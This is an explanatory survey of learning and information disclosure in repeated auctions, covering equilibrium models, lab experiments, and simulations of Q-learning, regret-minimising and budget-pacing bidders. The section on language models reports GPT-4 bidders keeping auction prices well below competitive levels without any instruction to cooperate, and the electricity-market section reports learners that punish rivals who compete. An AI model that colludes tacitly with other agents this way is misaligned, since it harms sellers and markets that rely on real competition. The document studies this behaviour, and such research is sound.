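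If the auctioneer publishes only the winning bid, high-limit bidders can again pool at 5. A bidder that outbids the others would win and so reveal its limit. In the example, this would earn it 0.65 per round instead of 1. The condition for pooling is

1/(*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − *δ* + *δ*(1 − *q*)ⁿ,

which two bidders with a *δ* of 0.9 meet if *q* is at least 0.56. The threshold is slightly lower than with all bids public, because a high-limit rival has no reason to hide from a bidder that has revealed itself. Its losing bids are secret, and it can't win without bidding above 5.

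But for every *q*, *δ* and number of bidders, there is also an equilibrium in which high-limit bidders always bid more than 5. If the others do so, a bid of 5 can win only when all the rivals have low limits, and then a bid just above 5 would have been better. When the bid loses, nobody sees it, so it can't mislead anyone. The overall distribution of bids and the average price are the same as when bidders learn only whether they won, but here the bidders randomize again in every round.

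Bergemann and Hörner don't predict which of the two equilibria the bidders would play. The following table compares the average prices for two bidders.

| What bidders learn | *q* = ¾, *δ* = 0.9 | *q* = ¾, *δ* near 1 | *q* = ¼, *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether they won | 6.03 | 6.125 | 5.11 |
| All bids | 5 | 5 | 5.125 |
| The winning bid | 5 or 6.03 | 5 or 6.125 | 5.11 |

When high limits are rare, full disclosure raises the price slightly, because bidders no longer have to lower their bids to learn about their rivals. When high limits are common, the seller loses far more through pooling than it gains when they are rare. Pooling also wastes value, since a bidder with a limit of 5 wins half the rounds against one with a limit of 7.

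Bergemann and Hörner suspect that the equilibrium in the top row, where bidders learn only whether they won, is unique, but they could not prove it. For the entries with pooling, there may be other equilibria in which high-limit bidders pool only some of the time. The published version, *Should First-Price Auctions Be Transparent?* (2018), keeps the main conclusion that only the rule that discloses the least excludes pooling.

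Secrecy requires bidders to trust the auctioneer, a drawback that the model leaves out. An auctioneer that reveals only wins and losses could give the item to the lower bidder in one round to make the higher bidder raise its bids, or take bribes with little risk of discovery.

### Laboratory evidence

Bergemann and Hörner cite experiments by Cason, Kannan and Siebert (2009), in which more detailed public feedback lowered revenue and participants pooled. For the pattern of falling and constant bids, they cite Selten and Buchta's *Experimental Sealed Bid First Price Auctions with Directly Observed Bid Functions* (1994), which appeared in a book in 1999.

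In that experiment, nine groups of three people each took part in 50 first-price auctions. Before every auction, each person drew an on-screen curve that gave a bid for every possible limit. The computer then drew new limits and read the bids off the curves. After winning, people tended to lower their curve at the limit they had just been given, or leave it unchanged. After losing at a price below their limit, they tended to raise it or leave it unchanged.

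The winners' behaviour fits the model better than the losers', since high-limit losers in the model wait instead of raising their bids. Even the fit for winners may be a coincidence, because the limits changed every round and winning taught a bidder little about what the same rival would be willing to pay next time. Selten and Buchta explain both tendencies with a much simpler rule called learning direction theory, in which people consider what would have worked better last time and adjust in that direction. They compare this to an archer who misses a tree trunk to the right and then aims further left.

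*Individual Behavior of First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Neugebauer and Selten, 2002) came closer to the model by keeping the limit fixed. Each of 174 people bid in 100 auctions, always with a limit of 100, against two to eight computer bidders that bid random numbers from 0 to 100. Each person received one of three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Lowered bid after a win | Raised bid after a loss |
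|---|---|---|
| Only whether they won | 60% | 60% |
| The winning bid | 59% | 65% |
| The highest rival bid, even after a win | 63% | 62% |

Random bidding would also produce some of this pattern, because a high bid is more likely to win and the next bid is likely to be lower. But 92% of the people moved in the predicted direction more often than chance would explain. They left their bid unchanged after only 11% to 14% of losses, so few of them waited as the model's losers do.

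The computer bidders drew new bids every time and did not respond to anyone, so people could learn nothing about their limits and had no reason to hide their own. People still lowered their bids after winning and raised them after losing, which suggests that this pattern is weak evidence of strategic probing.

Feedback affected bids, though not as in the model. With four computer rivals, the best bid was 80. People averaged 76.9 when they learned only whether they had won, 85.8 when they saw the winning bid, and 74.3 when they always saw the highest rival bid. Neugebauer and Selten attribute the 85.8 average to lopsided information. A bidder who loses and sees the winning bid knows how much more would have been enough, but one who wins does not know how much less would have been enough. A learning program that reacts to its latest results could show the same upward drift without reasoning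 about its rivals.

### What two possible limits leave open

When bidders learn only whether they won, the analysis stays manageable because there are only two possible limits, so a single bid above the low one can reveal everything. Each bidder has beliefs about its rival's limit, about its rival's beliefs, and so on, but all of this uncertainty disappears as soon as the first winner loses. With three or more limits, a loss would show only that the rival's limit is above some level. Bergemann and Hörner see no hope of an explicit formula if limits can take any value in a range.

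Pooling does not seem to depend on having two types of bidder. In *Private Information in Sequential Common-Value Auctions*, Hörner and Jamison (2006) studied two bidders who have different information about an item worth the same to both. They allowed any number of possible signals and made all bids public. When both bidders have private information and are patient, they earn at least as much as if both always bid the lowest value that either could expect. Hörner and Jamison place this result in the tradition of "collusion without conspiracy". But it is for common values and relies on restrictions on how bidders may interpret unexpected bids.

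The few results for private limits that can take any value in a range cover only two auctions, and they rank the disclosure rules differently. Tu found that the seller earns the most by announcing the winning bid, less by announcing both bids, and the least by revealing only who won. However, Āzacis (2020) points out in *Information disclosure by a seller in sequential first-price auctions* that Tu considered only strategies in which a higher limit always means a higher bid. Such strategies exclude pooling, which causes most of the harm in the two-limit model, and under some disclosure rules they form no equilibrium.

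The advantage of secrecy to the seller also depends on bidders' limits persisting from one auction to the next. Āzacis analyzed two successive auctions with two bidders, each with a high or low limit for each item. If a bidder's limit is high for both items or low for both, any disclosure after the first auction hurts the seller. If each bidder has a high limit for exactly one item, as when one collector wants the Rembrandt and another the Picasso, some disclosure helps the seller. This is because a bidder who wants the second item hides it by bidding aggressively for the first, sometimes above its limit for that item.

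If limits change at random between rounds, the effect on probing is unclear. A winner has less to fear from losing, because its rival's high limit may not last. But it also gains less from learning that its rival is weak, since the rival may be strong again by the next round.

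## Two Q-learning bidders with the same limit

The patient bidders in Bergemann and Hörner's model consider what each bid would reveal about their limits. A Q-learning bidder keeps only a score for each possible bid and has no beliefs about its rival. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022), two such programs with the same limit bid against each other. The seller received almost the full limit in second-price auctions but only about a quarter of it in first-price auctions.

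### The update and exploration rules

After bidding *b* and gaining *r*, the program changes *Q*(*b*), its estimate of that bid's long-run value, to

(1 − *α*)*Q*(*b*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*].

After a win, the gain *r* is the limit minus the price. After a loss, it is 0. The discount factor is *γ*, and max *Q*, the highest estimate for any bid, stands for what the program can earn from the next round on. The learning rate *α* determines how far a new result moves the old estimate. Banchio and Skrzypacz set *α* to 0.05 and *γ* to 0.99.

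Suppose the limit is 1 and the program's best bid is 0.30, with an estimate of 35. If it wins a first-price auction with this bid, it gains 0.70, and the estimate becomes

0.95 × 35 + 0.05 × (0.70 + 0.99 × 35) = 35.0175.

If the program loses, the estimate becomes 34.9825. One result barely changes it, and if the program wins half the time, the changes cancel out and the estimate stays at 35.

The program makes a random bid with probability *ε* and otherwise makes the bid with the highest estimate. In the main simulations, *ε* was 0.025 × *e*^(−0.0002*t*) in round *t*. Each bidder therefore made only about 125 random bids per run, almost all of them in the first 25,000 rounds. But every estimate started higher than anything the bidder could earn, so the program kept trying all the bids until the results had lowered their estimates.

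Apart from these estimates, the programs had no record of earlier rounds, so they could not learn a rule such as bidding low unless the rival has just bid high.

### Low bids in only one format

Both bidders had a limit of 1 and could choose among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. After each auction, they learned only whether they had won. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 simulations of each format, with a million auctions in each. They discarded the few simulations that had not settled, meaning those in which either bidder's preferred bid changed in the last 1,000 rounds.

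With these bids, the only one-shot equilibrium of the second-price auction is for both to bid 0.95. The first-price auction has two, with both bidding 0.95 or both bidding 0.90. The second-price learners always settled on 0.95. The first-price learners also settled on equal bids, but these varied widely from run to run. The seller's revenue averaged 0.24, and each bidder earned about 0.38 per round, compared with 0.025 if both had bid 0.95.

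The programs might have stopped experimenting before learning that a higher bid would earn more. Banchio and Skrzypacz therefore ran a simulation of 100 million auctions in which *ε* stayed at 0.001. The second-price learners still bid 0.95 most of the time, and the first-price learners still mostly bid much less. But the first-price learners no longer settled, and instead moved among several low bids throughout the simulation.

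### Outbidding by one step and drifting back

If both bidders make the same bid *b* for long enough, each gains (1 − *b*)/2 per round on average, and the estimate approaches

(1 − *b*)/(2(1 − *γ*)).

With a *γ* of 0.99, this is 35 for a bid of 0.30 and 32.5 for a bid of 0.35. The bidders are better off at 0.30, but either could do better still by bidding 0.35 while the other stays at 0.30.

Suppose both have been bidding 0.30 for a long time, and bidder A occasionally tries 0.35. A wins whenever it bids 0.35, and its estimate for that bid moves towards 0.65 + 0.99 × 35 = 35.3. Once this estimate passes 35, the estimate for bidding 0.30, A switches to 0.35. Its gain rises to 0.65 per round and the estimate for 0.35 keeps growing.

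Bidder B now loses every round, and each loss lowers its estimate for 0.30 by 0.05%. When that estimate falls below the one for another bid, B switches to that bid. If the new bid is below 0.35, B keeps losing and soon tries another. If it is above 0.35, B wins and A has to search. The search pauses only when both programs have their highest estimate for the same bid.

Suppose that bid is 0.35. Both now win half the time, so their estimates for 0.35 drift towards 32.5, and the distance to this value halves about every 1,400 rounds. But A's estimate for 0.30 is still about 35, because A last bid 0.30 when B was bidding it too. When A's estimate for 0.35 falls below its estimate for 0.30, A goes back to 0.30. B's estimate for 0.30 fell only until another bid had a higher estimate, so B may soon go back too. If both go back at about the same time, they again split the wins at 0.30. If only one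 does, it loses, and its estimate for 0.30 starts to fall.

Banchio and Skrzypacz saw this pattern in the long simulation, where long spells of equal bids alternated with short searches. In one spell, both bidders bid 0.20 while their estimates for 0.25 and 0.30 slowly rose. When those estimates overtook the one for 0.20, the bidders began a search that ended with both bidding 0.30. In the main simulations, the random bids died out, which would leave each pair at whatever point in the cycle it had reached. This may explain why the final bids varied so much.

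The second-price auction lacks the downward half of the cycle. If B bids 0.30 in a first-price auction, A learns that 0.35 wins just as often as 0.80 and costs much less. In a second-price auction, A pays 0.30 either way, so it has no reason to lower a bid of 0.80. B then has to bid above 0.80 to win, and the bids rise to 0.95.

### Other explanations for the difference

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested three other explanations before settling on this one.

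Learners might bid more competitively in second-price auctions because bidders in them have a dominant strategy. To test this, Banchio and Skrzypacz made the winner pay a weighted average of the two bids. Bidders then have a dominant strategy only when all the weight is on the lower bid. But the learners still always reached the competitive bids when the weight on the lower bid was high enough, and low bids became gradually more common as that weight fell.

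**Few profitable deviations.** When both bidders bid 0.35 in a second-price auction, either can raise its profit with any higher bid. In a first-price auction, only bids from 0.40 to 0.65 do this, so a random experiment is less likely to help. When Banchio and Skrzypacz restricted experiments to the bids directly above and below the current one, so that one of the two was profitable in each format, the results hardly changed.

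Trouble finding low bids does not seem to explain why second-price learners bid high. When Banchio and Skrzypacz started both bidders at 0.40 and let them experiment ten times as often at first, the second-price bids still climbed to the competitive level, while the first-price bids stayed low.

To test their explanation, they added an artificial pull towards lower bids. A program would make the lowest bid whose estimated value was within 0.3 of the highest estimate, with a probability that shrank over time. Learners in second-price auctions then also tended to end up bidding below the competitive level. This is weaker evidence than the other tests because it shows that a downward pull is enough to produce low bids, but not that one did so in the original simulations. The weighted-average auctions support the explanation more directly, since a winner gains less from lowering its bid when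 that bid has less weight in the price.

### How low the bids go

The bidders would earn the most if both bid 0.05, but they rarely settled on that bid. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute this to the early rounds, when the rival's bids are close to random. In those rounds a bid of 0.50 wins about half the time and a bid of 0.05 only about 5% of the time, so the bidders form poor estimates of what the lowest bids earn. When the bidders could also bid 0 or less, which never won, a bid of 0.05 won almost 30% of the time in the early rounds. The bidders then settled on the lowest winning bids more often.

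A minimum price of 0.20 had a similar side effect. Bids below it could not win, which made it easier for the programs to find the lowest bid that could. The distribution of final bids looked much like the original with the part below 0.20 cut off, rather than shifted up as a whole.

More competition raised the bids but did not eliminate low bidding. With three learners, some simulations ended at 0.95, but none did when *γ* was 0.999. Banchio and Skrzypacz also added an outsider that bid at random between 0 and 1. Two colluding bidders would then earn the most by each bidding 0.50, but the learners mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65. First-price bids also stayed low when one bidder's limit was 0.83 instead of 1.

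### Telling bidders the lowest winning bid

When Google switched to first-price auctions, it began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. With two bidders, this is the rival's bid, and a program can use it to update its estimates for all possible bids after each round. Researchers call this synchronous updating. In asynchronous updating, the program updates only the estimate for the bid it made.

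Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 500 first-price simulations with synchronous updating, and the bids rose to nearly the competitive level. Suppose both bidders are at 0.35. The update now compares these gains:

| Bid | Gain against a rival bid of 0.35 |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.325 on average |
| 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 |

Both programs learn that 0.40 is the best bid and move up a step. They also learn that 0.30 would now lose, so their estimate for that bid no longer reflects the profits it made earlier. At every level below 0.90, outbidding the rival by one step likewise earns more than matching it. At 0.90, both options earn 0.05. The price sometimes drops when both bidders experiment with low bids at once, but it then climbs back step by step.

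Synchronous updating also makes the programs shortsighted. The term *γ* max *Q* is the same for every bid, so when all bids are updated together, which bid ranks highest depends only on the gains against the rival's recent bids.

Disclosing more can instead lower the price among patient bidders who reason about each other's limits. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that feedback could also backfire with more capable programs. A program that stores the last two bids and learns a separate set of estimates for each pair could use the feedback to detect deviations or take turns with its rival.

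### Language models with the same feedback

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the same kind of first-price auction. Two copies of GPT-4 had the same limit of 1, 3.2 or 10 and were told the lowest winning bid after every round. Each copy's prompt contained the results of the last 100 rounds and its own notes from the previous round.

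All the prompts instructed the model to maximize its user's long-run profit and to explore many strategies. They differed mainly in one clause, which was that lower bids lead to lower payments in half the prompts and that higher bids make winning more likely in the other half. Both statements are true in any first-price auction, and none of the prompts mentioned cooperation.

In 24 runs of 300 auctions each, models with the clause about lower payments earned an average of 11.5% of the limit per round. Since the two bidders' profits and the price add up to the limit, the price must have averaged about 77% of it. Models with the clause about winning earned 0.6%, so the price must have averaged about 99%. The feedback that made Q-learners compete was therefore not enough to make GPT-4 compete under the prompt about lower payments.

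The auction runs date from March 2024 and don't show how the low bids were sustained. But in experiments with sellers who set prices, Fish and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with text about avoiding a price war, and the model then chose higher prices. In a later test with GPT-5.2, two sellers still charged prices about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, but this test did not include auctions.

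### Equilibrium or failure to learn

Two Q-learners that both bid 0.30 are not in a one-shot equilibrium, because either could raise its average gain from 0.35 to 0.65 by bidding 0.35. Low bids could still be a repeated-game equilibrium, and Banchio and Skrzypacz derive how patient the bidders would have to be. For 19 bid levels, their formulas give these minimum values of *γ*:

| Arrangement | First-price | Second-price |
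|---|---|---|
| Both bid 0.05, and any deviation leads to bids of 0.95 forever | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Bidders take turns to win, with the same punishment | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Rotation is easy to sustain under the second-price rule because the bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 and still pay only 0.05, while a rival would have to pay 0.95 to win out of turn. With a *γ* of 0.99, both arrangements are possible in both formats. The theory of repeated games therefore gives no reason to expect low prices only in first-price auctions. If anything, it suggests that they are more likely in second-price auctions.

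*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) describes the distinction Calvano and colleagues drew in 2023 between genuine and spurious collusion. In genuine collusion, the programs have learned to punish a rival that competes and reward one that does not. In spurious collusion, they have experimented too little to discover that competing would be profitable.

Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders don't fit either description well. They have not learned to punish. A program that has been losing changes its bid because the old one no longer earns anything, and it would do the same if the rival had bid higher by accident. But the programs do find the profitable deviation repeatedly, at least if they never stop experimenting, and the low bids return each time.

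The programs misjudge the value of the bids they are not using. A program returns to 0.30 because of an estimate it formed when its rival also bid 0.30. The feedback experiment supports this reading, since the low bids disappeared once the programs could keep all their estimates up to date. The low bids are thus closer to a failure to learn than to an agreement, although both bidders profit from them.

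The 2022 simulations do not show whether Q-learning is a learning equilibrium, because that depends on what a bidder would earn with a different program, and both bidders used Q-learning throughout. Suppose a Q-learning rival's estimates are 35 for a bid of 0.30 and 34 for its next-best bid. A program built to exploit it could bid 0.35 and win about 58 rounds in a row before the rival tried another bid. The program's later earnings would depend on which bid the rival settled on.

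### Testing for punishment in electricity markets

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tested learned bids directly for signs of tacit collusion. They simulated four generators that sold power over a small network. Each generator used neural networks to learn how much to ask above its cost, based on its own past bids and results and on past prices. The generators trained for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 markets, which differed in demand, costs and whether the power lines had capacity limits.

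The researchers first calculated how much more a generator could earn in a single round with its best reply to the others' learned bids, as a share of its current profit. For two Q-learners at 0.30, the same measure would be 0.30/0.35, or 86%. A positive figure shows that the bids are not a one-shot equilibrium, but not why the generator forgoes the extra profit. They therefore used it, along with other criteria, to choose three suspicious markets for further tests:

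- **Forced deviation.** They made one generator switch to its best reply in each round. Collusion predicts that the others will cut their asking prices for a while, making the deviation less profitable, and then raise them again.
- **Short sight.** They retrained the generators with very little memory and very little weight on future profit, which should make collusion harder to learn.
- **Continued best replies.** Starting from the learned bids, they let the generators take turns to switch to their best replies. If the bids were collusive, the first to switch should gain at first and end up with less than before.

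In two of the three markets, the other generators punished the deviator and later relented. Best replies also lowered profits in the end. When the researchers retrained the generators to be shortsighted, the punishment disappeared but the asking prices did not systematically fall. Part of the high prices therefore came from the network, because a local generator can charge more without help from its rivals when the lines into its area are full.

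In the third market, prices were also above the competitive level, but none of the three tests indicated collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute these prices to market power alone. The two positive results show that learners with a memory can learn punishments, which Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders could not represent. The results don't show how common collusion is, because Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose the most suspicious cases.

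### Procurement simulations in which coordination was rare

Other learners mostly fail to keep prices up. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) simulates firms that compete for public contracts. In every round, each firm asks either a fair price or a higher one. The firms share a larger profit if they all ask the higher price, but if any firm asks the fair price, those that asked more get nothing.

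The table shows how often two equal firms made each combination of choices at the end of training.

| Learning method | Both fair | Both high | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| *ε*-greedy | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| Policy gradient (neural network) | 52% | 10% | 38% |
| Deep Q-learning (neural network) | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| Upper confidence bound | 40% | 58% | 2% |

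Two firms that chose their prices by coin toss would both ask the high price 25% of the time, and under four of the five methods the firms did so less often. The *ε*-greedy firms chose at random 30% of the time, and their results were almost exactly those of firms that always ask the fair price the rest of the time.

The exception, upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to the average result of each option that the program has rarely tried, and picks the option with the highest total. It makes no random choices. Two equal firms that use it have the same experience and so keep making the same choice, which means they hardly ever find out what one of them would gain by asking less. They can only compare both asking the high price with both asking the fair one, and the high price looks better. This is a very pure case of spurious collusion. It was also fragile, since the share of rounds in which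 all firms asked the high price fell to 8% with five unequal firms.

These results are consistent with Banchio and Skrzypacz's. Sadoune and colleagues tested whether learners can solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both are worse off if both do. The cycle in the first-price auction can arise only with a finer scale of bids. With only two possible prices, a firm cannot undercut its rival by a small step, and prices cannot drift back through nearby levels.

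### Conflicting results on the auction format

Rawat challenges the 2022 result more directly. Rawat varied ten settings at once, rather than one at a time, in a factorial design, which balances the combinations so that a regression can separate the effect of each setting. All bidders were Q-learners with a limit of 1. Rawat simulated each of the 512 combinations twice, with 100,000 auctions per simulation.

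Average revenue at the end was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Going from two to four bidders raised revenue by 21.3% of its average, 28 times the effect of the auction format. Raising *γ* from 0 to 0.95 lowered revenue by about 0.09.

The average across all settings could hide a large difference in the conditions of the 2022 experiment. But for two bidders with a *γ* of 0.95 and asynchronous updating, the effects that Rawat reports add up to a first-price revenue only about 0.02 below the second-price revenue. The gap in 2022 was 0.71. Several differences between the experiments may account for this:

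- **Experimentation.** Rawat's bidders started with entirely random bids and reduced the randomness over the first 90% of each run. With *ε*-greedy exploration and a linear decline, about 45,000 of a bidder's 100,000 bids were random, compared with about 125 in a million in 2022. Two bidders can hardly keep returning to the same low bid if the rival's bids are that erratic. Rawat cites theoretical work by Banchio and Mantegazza in which Q-learners fall into step with each other when they explore rarely.
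- **Patience.** With a *γ* of 0.99, a losing bid is still credited with 99% of the best estimate, so a low bid never falls far behind and the program soon tries it again. With a *γ* of 0, as in half of Rawat's runs, its estimate falls towards 0.
- **Bids equal to the limit.** Rawat's bidders could bid 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1. In a second-price auction, a bidder whose rival bids 1 earns nothing whatever it does, so nothing keeps its own bid high, and its bid sets the price. Banchio and Skrzypacz left out bids of 1 to avoid such indifference. This could be why second-price revenue was only 0.813 in Rawat's simulations, when it was 0.95 in theirs.
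- **Combinations of settings.** Rawat's regression measures the effects of single settings and pairs of settings. If bids fall to 0.24 only when there are two bidders, a high *γ*, asynchronous updating and a first-price rule all at once, it would largely miss this.

Rawat did not start from the 2022 settings and change them one by one, so the results can't show which of these differences matters most.

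The two experiments also gave different results for feedback. In Rawat's simulations, synchronous updating lowered average revenue by about 0.07. The reported effects imply a loss of about 0.11 in second-price auctions and 0.03 in first-price auctions. Bids equal to the limit could again be part of the reason, since with synchronous updating a bidder quickly learns that it can gain nothing against a rival that bids 1. Rawat's simulations did not show the large gain in first-price revenue that Banchio and Skrzypacz found. Synchronous updating may raise revenue only where bids would otherwise be very low.

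### Bidders with other methods and budgets

Rawat repeated the comparison with other bidding methods. In these experiments, limits changed from round to round.

| Bidding method | First-price revenue compared with second-price | Strongest influence on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, limits fixed at 1 | +0.8% (not significant) | Number of bidders |
| Q-learning, changing limits | −11.0% | Number of bidders |
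| Upper confidence bound | −19.0% | Number of bidders |
| Thompson sampling | −8.7% | Number of bidders |
| Budget pacing, multiplicative | +9.0% | Size of budgets |
| Budget pacing, proportional-integral | +28.7% | Size of budgets |

The bandit methods (upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling) used each round's information about the limit to predict what every bid would earn. The differences in their results are in the same direction as those Banchio and Skrzypacz found, but much smaller.

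Budget-pacing programs, which are common on large advertising platforms, instead spread a fixed budget over a long series of auctions, here 1,000. The program bids some multiple of its limit in each auction, lowering the multiple if it is spending too fast and raising it if it is spending too slowly. The two versions in the table adjust the multiple differently, but with both, the seller earned more from first-price auctions.

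Rawat treats the simulations as black boxes and does not explain the reversal. But the reversal means that the right remedy for low bids depends on their cause. Paced bidders with tight budgets bid well below their limits to make their money last, and in the data this can look like collusion. If a platform responded by switching from first-price to second-price auctions, as the Q-learning results of 2022 would suggest, its revenue would fall further.

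## Regret-minimising bidders with unequal limits

Regret-minimising algorithms guarantee that, over a long series of auctions, a bidder will earn almost as much per round as the best single bid would have earned against the same rival bids, whatever the rivals do. Q-learning offers no guarantee of earnings when rivals are learning too. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing bid in a way consistent with regret-minimising learning. For some of these algorithms, researchers can prove where the price settles, but low regret alone does not rule out prices far below the competitive benchmark.

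### Regret and multiplicative weights

Let *b*ₜ be a bidder's bid in round *t*, *r*ₜ the highest rival bid, and *u*(*b*, *r*) the gain from bidding *b* against *r*. The bidder's regret after *T* rounds is

*R*(*T*) = [max over *b* of Σ *u*(*b*, *r*ₜ)] − Σ *u*(*b*ₜ, *r*ₜ),

where both sums run over all *T* rounds. Suppose a bidder with a limit of 7 bids 6 for ten rounds against a rival that always bids 4. It gains 10, but would have gained 20 by always bidding 5, so its regret is 10. If it then switches to 5 for good, its regret stays at 10, which is only 0.01 per round after 1,000 rounds. An algorithm is regret-minimising if regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run.

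Regret minimisation rules out some kinds of bid suppression. If bidders with limits of 7 and 5 both bid 1 forever, the stronger one gains 3 per round on average but could have gained 5 by always bidding 2, so its regret grows by 2 every round.

Multiplicative weights is a standard regret-minimising algorithm. It gives every possible bid a weight and chooses each bid with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each bid's weight by *e*^(*ηg*), where *g* is what that bid would have gained and *η* is the learning rate. To calculate *g* for every possible bid, the bidder has to know the highest rival bid. EXP3, a variant, needs only the result of the bidder's own bid.

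Suppose the bidders with limits of 7 and 5 both use multiplicative weights, start with equal weights and always bid below their limits. At first, the weaker bidder bids at random from 0 to 4. The stronger bidder's best bids are then 3 and 4, which earn 2.8 and 2.7 on average, so the weights on those bids grow fastest. The table shows what the weaker bidder can gain once the stronger one bids 3 or more.

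| Weaker bidder's bid | Gain against 3 | Gain against 4 | Gain against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the weaker bidder bids 2 and loses to a bid of 3, the weights of its low bids stay the same, but the weights of 3 and 4 grow. With an *η* of 0.1, they grow by 10.5%, and the probability of each rises from 20% to 21.2%. After 20 rounds against a bid of 3, the weaker bidder has an 83% chance of bidding 3 or 4.

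The stronger bidder now does better with 4 than with 3. Against a 4, the weaker bidder can gain only by bidding 4 too, so it comes to favour that bid over its others. If the weaker bidder bids 4 in a share *p* of the rounds and less in the rest, the stronger bidder earns an average of 3 − 1.5*p* by bidding 4 and 2 by bidding 5. Once *p* passes two thirds, 5 is the better bid. The stronger bidder then wins at 5, the competitive price, and the weaker bidder's weights stop changing because none of its bids would gain anything. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated two such bidders with limits of 1 and 0.5, and their bids converged to the corresponding outcome.

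Bidders who don't know how long the series will last usually lower the learning rate over time. In the version that Deng and colleagues use, a bid's weight is *e* raised to the product of the current rate and the bid's total gain so far. Once the weaker bidder has stopped gaining, its totals stay constant while the rate falls, so the probabilities of its bids drift back towards equality. This may explain why the weaker bidder did not appear to converge in their simulation with limits of 8 and 6, although the stronger one appeared to converge to a bid of 6.

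### Proofs for fixed limits

In 1998, Hon-Snir and colleagues proved convergence for a simpler kind of learner, which forms a belief about its rivals' next bids and makes the bid that is best against that belief. In the basic version, fictitious play, a bidder expects its rivals to make each combination of bids as often as they have in the past. Other versions give more weight to recent rounds or use only a fixed number of them. Each bidder knows only its own limit, which stays the same throughout.

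These learners eventually settle on a one-shot equilibrium for the true limits if they never bid their limit or more, and if they repeat their last bid whenever it is still a best reply. The second condition is needed because a bidder that always loses is indifferent between its losing bids. In an example with limits of 9 and 5, the stronger bidder bids 5 in every round, while the weaker one cycles through the bids 4, 4, 1 forever, bidding 4 often enough to keep the price at 5.

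Fictitious play always makes the bid that looks best, so a rival that can predict it can exploit it. To guarantee low regret against every rival, an algorithm has to randomize. Deng and colleagues therefore studied a broader class, mean-based algorithms, which includes fictitious play, multiplicative weights and *ε*-greedy learning with a falling share of random bids. A mean-based algorithm has a probability close to zero of making any bid whose average past gain is clearly below that of another bid. Both this probability and the margin that counts as clear shrink to zero over time.

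The finding that convergence depends on how many bidders share the highest limit follows from how bidders learn to avoid low bids, one after another. Suppose two bidders have a limit of 7. Against a rival bid of 0, bidding 0 gains 3.5 on average and bidding 1 gains 6. Bidding 1 is also better against a bid of 1, and no worse against anything higher, so both bidders learn to avoid 0. Once bids of 0 are rare, the same comparison eliminates 1, then 2, and so on. The process stops at 5, because against a rival bid of 5, bidding 5 and bidding 6 both gain 1 on average. Two bidders therefore end up at 5 or 6. If a third bidder also has a limit of 7, a three-way tie at 5 gains only two thirds on average, so all three go up to 6.

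The algorithm and chance determine which of the two equilibria a pair reaches. Deng and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per algorithm with two bidders who each had a limit of 4. With *ε*-greedy learning, the bidders settled on 2 in 868 runs and on 3 in the other 132. With multiplicative weights, they always settled on 3.

The elimination can stall if only one bidder has the highest limit. In the simulations with limits of 8 and 6, the bids of *ε*-greedy learners cycled. The stronger bidder mostly bid 6, so the weaker one could profit only when the stronger one occasionally bid at random, and the best reply to those random bids is 3. When the weaker bidder dropped to 3, the stronger one lowered its bid to 5. The weaker bidder then also bid 5 to win half the time, and the stronger one went back to 6. The bids didn't converge, but the stronger bidder's usual bids stayed within one unit of the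 benchmark.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove a more general result for two mean-based bidders in a first-price auction. If the long-run frequencies of their bids converge, the stronger bidder's bids must lie between two bid increments below the weaker bidder's limit and one increment above it. With limits of $7 and $5 and bids in cents, the stronger bidder bids between $4.98 and $5.01 and fails to outbid its rival in at most about 1% of rounds. With bids in whole dollars, the range is $3 to $6, which is much less informative.

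### Why the loser of a second-price auction stops learning

In a second-price auction, the same learners can end up with a much lower price. When Kolumbus and Nisan simulated multiplicative weights with limits of 1 and 0.5, the stronger bidder won almost every round but paid only about 0.27 on average. They proved that the long-run average price stays below the weaker bidder's limit.

Their proof applies to limits of 7 and 5 as follows, with bids up to and including the limit:

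1. For the weaker bidder, 5 is a dominant bid, so its weight never falls behind that of another bid. The weaker bidder starts with six equally likely bids and keeps bidding 5 at least a sixth of the time.
2. Whenever it does, the stronger bidder would gain 2 by bidding 6 or 7, but at most 1 by bidding 5 or less. The stronger bidder therefore soon stops making these lower bids.
3. From then on, the weaker bidder gains nothing from any bid, so its weights stop changing. They lean towards high bids, which would have won some of the early rounds, but every bid from 0 to 5 keeps a positive probability.

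If the weaker bidder's six bids were equally likely, the average price would be 2.5. The stronger bidder gets this lower price without changing its bid, so the weaker one never has a reason to bid higher again. In a first-price auction, the stronger bidder would have to lower its own bid to pay less, which would give the weaker one such a reason. In the 2022 simulations of Q-learners with equal limits, by contrast, low bids emerged in the first-price format.

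### When it pays to mislead one's own agent

Kolumbus and Nisan ask whether users should give their bidding agents their true limits. Suppose one user has a limit of 7 and reports it truthfully, while the other has a limit of 5 but reports 20. In a second-price auction, the second user's agent wins almost every round, and the first user's agent spreads its bids between 0 and 7. If these bids are nearly equally likely, the average price is 3.5, and the user who lied gains 1.5 per round instead of nothing.

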